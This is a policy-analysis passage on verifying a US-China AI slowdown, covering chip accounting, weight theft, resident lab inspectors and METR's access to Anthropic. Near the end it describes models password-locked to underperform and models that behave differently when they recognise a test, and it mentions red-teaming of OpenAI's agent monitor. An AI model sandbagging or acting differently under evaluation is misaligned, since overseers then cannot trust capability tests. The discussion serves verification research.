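Past smuggling suggests that the plan's range could be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of today's 20.2 million chips, if each counts as roughly one H100e. That is more than twice the top of the range. But smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden, because many are probably in commercial data centres, which China would have to declare under a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also argues that a project built on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. His argument is convincing only if pace depends mainly on chips.

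A better algorithm could weaken that link. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that now needs 100,000 H100e would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and satellites could no longer reliably find the site. One critic of the plan argues that hardware may already be sufficient in principle, and that a covert project lacks only the right method. By a common estimate, the human brain performs about a thousand trillion operations a second, and 1.5 million H100e can perform roughly three million times as many.

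The *AI 2040* team replies that compute is a key driver of progress, and a reader who agrees estimates that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on it. If so, a small project would also discover less. The team adds that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research, and *AI 2040* describes a public breakthrough in models that keep learning after release as a huge gift to any covert project. Another critic wants governments to restrict the spread of new AI research instead. Kokotajlo is open to that but worries that it would make public debate about AI's dangers worse. A contributor to the scenario suggests a version that would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve more slowly, and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years.

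Chip accounting is least useful against copying, because a state that steals a model's weights needs no training run. Distillation needs some training, but much less than building a model from scratch. Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using distillation to get near-frontier models cheaply. Under the plan, every country would have access to the approved models, so a thief would gain less by stealing one and would not pull ahead.

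Even if a rival had not trained a frontier model, it could still have one by copying it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden frontier model, split equally between one it trained and one it copied. If inspections had a 90% chance of detecting a trained model and a 10% chance of detecting a copied one, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 5%. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from a copied model.

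The best way to prevent copying is to guard the original model, so the plan would limit how fast data can leave a data centre. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a trillion bytes at one byte per parameter, and a thief sending them out at 1,000 bytes a second would need more than 30 years. Guards would also search staff for storage devices. These measures could not protect models that have already been stolen.

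## Could inspectors inside AI laboratories settle the question?

Inspectors who count chips can estimate the maximum size of a hidden project, but they learn little about how a known company uses the chips it declares. Inspectors working inside the company could learn much more. They would be testing a claim about a single site, with far better access than the writers who toured Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026 had.

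### Whole-Lab Inspection

Supporters of a joint American and Chinese slowdown put forward the most ambitious plan of this kind, Whole-Lab Inspection, in the second half of 2026. Each country would station inspectors at the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and read code, experiment logs, internal messages and records of chip use. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security, but could not start, stop or change anything.

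The plan's main attraction is that it needs no new technology. AI companies already log the computing jobs they run, and the plan's supporters say most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. A company would only have to let inspectors read what it already collects, and AI agents could search these records for anything a person should check. Technical checks such as signed records from chips would reveal fewer secrets, and governments could add them once the technology is ready. Until then, supporters think inspectors alone could sustain a slowdown for many years.

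The inspectors' role would be to enforce limits. They could pick out the largest computing jobs and check whether AI systems are doing research on their own successors, or read post-training data to see which skills it teaches. Anyone with this access would also learn how far behind a company is, because its internal test scores show how good its best model is and its plans show what it expects of the next one.

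A company would struggle to hide a large training run from inspectors inside its laboratory. The run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks and leave traces that inspectors could compare in power use, storage and the work of dozens of people. A small project is easier to hide because the company keeps the logs and could run the project on a separate system. Israel probably deceived the 1966 inspection team at Dimona in a similar way, by giving it false figures for the reactor's output. Resident inspectors would at least have time to notice if a well-known researcher seemed to be doing little work, which could be a sign of a hidden project.

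Companies' existing monitoring may also be weaker than the plan assumes. In October 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that one of its employees and one from the safety group Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. That system monitors AI agents rather than staff. OpenAI also wanted to know the system's faults, while a host with something to hide would have less reason to look for them.

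### Projects outside the companies

A government that wanted to keep racing could move the work to a classified laboratory that inspectors could not enter. The Soviet Union did something similar when it opened some of Biopreparat's institutes and kept its military laboratories closed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden frontier model, and a 60% chance that any such model is in a classified laboratory rather than a company. If inspectors searched every company perfectly and found nothing, the chance of a hidden model would still be just over 6%.

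The plan's supporters answer that chip tracking would reveal any large project outside the companies. That is a good answer for a frontier model trained from scratch, but not for a stolen model or for research that needs few chips.

Supporters of inspections also propose putting pressure on states that refuse entry. If a host keeps inspectors out of a known site, other governments could respond with export controls or sabotage without knowing what goes on inside. The supporters compare such sites to uranium enrichment plants, which they consider very hard to hide. But outsiders did not know about the enrichment hall at Yongbyon until North Korea showed it to Siegfried Hecker, and the first inspectors at Tarmiya in Iraq mistook an enrichment site for a chemical plant.

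It is also harder to pressure an equal into admitting inspectors. China and the United States both have military and intelligence computing sites that they would never open to each other, so a rule that punished every refusal would punish both. They could instead agree to exempt a few such sites up to a fixed number of chips, but each would then need a way to check the other's chip count without going inside. Even a legal right to demand an inspection may go unused, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

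### Secrets

Inspectors with this much access could take home whatever they learned. Supporters reply that secrets leak anyway, because researchers change employers, publish their work and post breakthroughs on company-wide channels, and because foreign states can bribe insiders or break into networks. On this view, Chinese inspectors in San Francisco would learn little that Beijing could not already get.

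AI companies still act as though they have secrets to protect. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic kept the architecture of its models from evaluators it had invited in, and it removed much of their evidence from the published results. An inspector could also ask an engineer what a piece of code is for, which a spy with a stolen file usually can't do.

The reply is stronger if the American lead rests mainly on chips, as Parrack argues, since a rival that knew every American method would still have far less compute. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American work closely, which suggests that methods matter a good deal. If inspections were mutual, Chinese inspectors would learn methods that helped China reduce the lead American inspectors were trying to measure. That would probably make Washington more reluctant, although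 Beijing might not want Americans to see smuggled chips or military contracts.

### How visible is algorithm research?

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, has looked at what inspectors would have to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is about how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research, but it does not specify which kinds.

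Inspectors' chances of finding secret research depend heavily on how many chips it needs. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could find every such cluster in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important behave differently at scale. A hidden team could therefore make a discovery on one server but would need many more chips to find out whether it works at scale. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing that larger experiment.

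For now, the small number of experts helps inspectors. Scher estimates that between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to track. This will change as AI systems take over the research, because developers can copy an AI system and run small ones on consumer hardware. Governments could monitor AI systems closely without the legal and moral objections to watching people, but only on chips they know about. Once AI systems can do the research alone, a covert project will no longer need human experts, and inspectors will lose one of their main leads.

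Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, in four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | Someone has to learn that the project exists |
| Declared companies | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance review of research plans | Inspectors must confirm that they see all the work |
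| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, screening of what users ask models to do | No use on undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting model weights and algorithms | Company security is unlikely to stop a capable state |

Resident auditors, the core of Whole-Lab Inspection, come second in Scher's informal ranking of the twelve methods for declared companies, behind AI systems that review code. The American nuclear regulator has set a precedent by keeping resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also sees particular value in checking large declared training runs for unfamiliar methods. A covert team that had made a discovery on a few chips would be tempted to use it on the biggest clusters, where inspectors could spot it.

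Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding them. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in a covert project would risk far more than losing a job, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the engineer and their whole family. Inspectors would then depend on defectors, as they did with Biopreparat.

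### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Foreign inspectors have never worked inside a rival's AI laboratory on these terms, so the nearest experience comes from evaluators whom companies have invited. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

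Anthropic publishes its own reports on the risks from its models. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

METR then got much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October its staff examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them figures on training compute, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October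 2026* (2026). Most of the staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was now responsible for most of the acceleration.

Access made a large difference. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. The evidence also surprised the evaluators, who had not expected a substantial acceleration.

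METR could also compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just under two and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have left readers with a different impression than the private one.

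Interviews alone could have misled the team. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, whereas METR estimated that the company's overall progress had doubled. Both could be true if AI speeds up only some of the work, but a visitor who heard only from enthusiastic engineers could not have judged the overall effect.

#### What METR could not establish

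METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 times the old one or as high as three times. Its estimate also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests.

This range matters for Amodei's argument. Suppose a rival is eight months behind, measured at the old rate of progress, and inspectors in its laboratories reach a conclusion as uncertain as METR's. The rival would reach the leader's present position in about six months at 1.3 times the old rate, but in less than three months at three times the old rate, so the inspectors could not say whether the leader could safely stop for four months.

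METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this finding because its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information. It might have reported a different conclusion if it had left halfway through its eleven weeks. The writers who toured Chinese laboratories had nine days to cover a whole industry.

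Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR warned that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's staff had doubts even though they had seen the removed evidence. They disagreed among themselves because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

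METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in the same weeks. In its 20 October review, it examined the claim that there was little risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. METR had also concluded from examples missing from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

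METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

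In mid-October, separately from the eleven-week study, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the removed material. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Some experts worry about independence because the companies choose their own evaluators.

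### A test shows the least a model can do

Inspectors inside a laboratory could test its unreleased models directly, which would remove one limit on the comparisons that CAISI and others make. But a test establishes only that a model can do at least what it did. A model that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or stopped too early. For example, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time.

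To show that a rival is behind, inspectors therefore need an upper limit on what its models can do. According to Scher's paper, nobody can yet establish such a limit. Testers can get closer by training the model further on the task, to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, but they never know how much ability remains undetected.

The host can also make a model look weaker than it is. Its engineers could train the model to answer badly unless a question contains a password, or show inspectors an earlier version. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, even if nobody intended it. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has a frontier model. If the host is honest and the tests would miss such a model only 5% of the time, a poor score lowers the estimate to about 1%. If a deceptive host could make the tests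 miss it 70% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 15%.

Inspectors with access to the laboratory's records could compare a model's test score with the compute used to train it and with the company's own results. A model that was trained with as much compute as the leading American models but scored far below them would deserve a closer look. Scher also proposes using tests to detect unexplained improvements in a company's models, which would be a reason to investigate under an agreement that restricts research.

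### From a willing company to a rival state

METR's experience comes from Anthropic, which wanted the evaluators there. The company encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and its co-founder agreed with many of their conclusions. METR's procedures depend on this goodwill. In 2025, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR said its own practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

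In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues called for frontier AI auditing, in which outsiders with access to confidential information verify what developers say about safety and security. They proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. They recommend the first level as a starting point for developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Only the fourth is meant to be strong enough for an international treaty, and it needs research before anyone could apply it. Whole-Lab Inspection would require that level of assurance immediately, from human inspectors.

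Treaty inspectors would have some advantages over METR. They could number in the hundreds, stay for years, and report to their own government without redactions. They could also arrive with leads from intelligence agencies, as the 1991 team did at Biopreparat. But they would rely more on translators, and Chinese engineers who spoke freely to American inspectors might be punished for it later. The host would also have a strong incentive to exploit the ambiguity that METR found in evidence from a cooperative company.

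Even so, inspectors on these terms could probably establish that a company's declared computers had not trained a frontier model, which is a stronger finding than any tour can support. They would have more trouble detecting a small team that kept its work off the record, and their estimates of the rival's speed would have at least METR's margin of error. To help measure how much inspectors would miss, a willing company could hide a mock project from the evaluators already in its offices.
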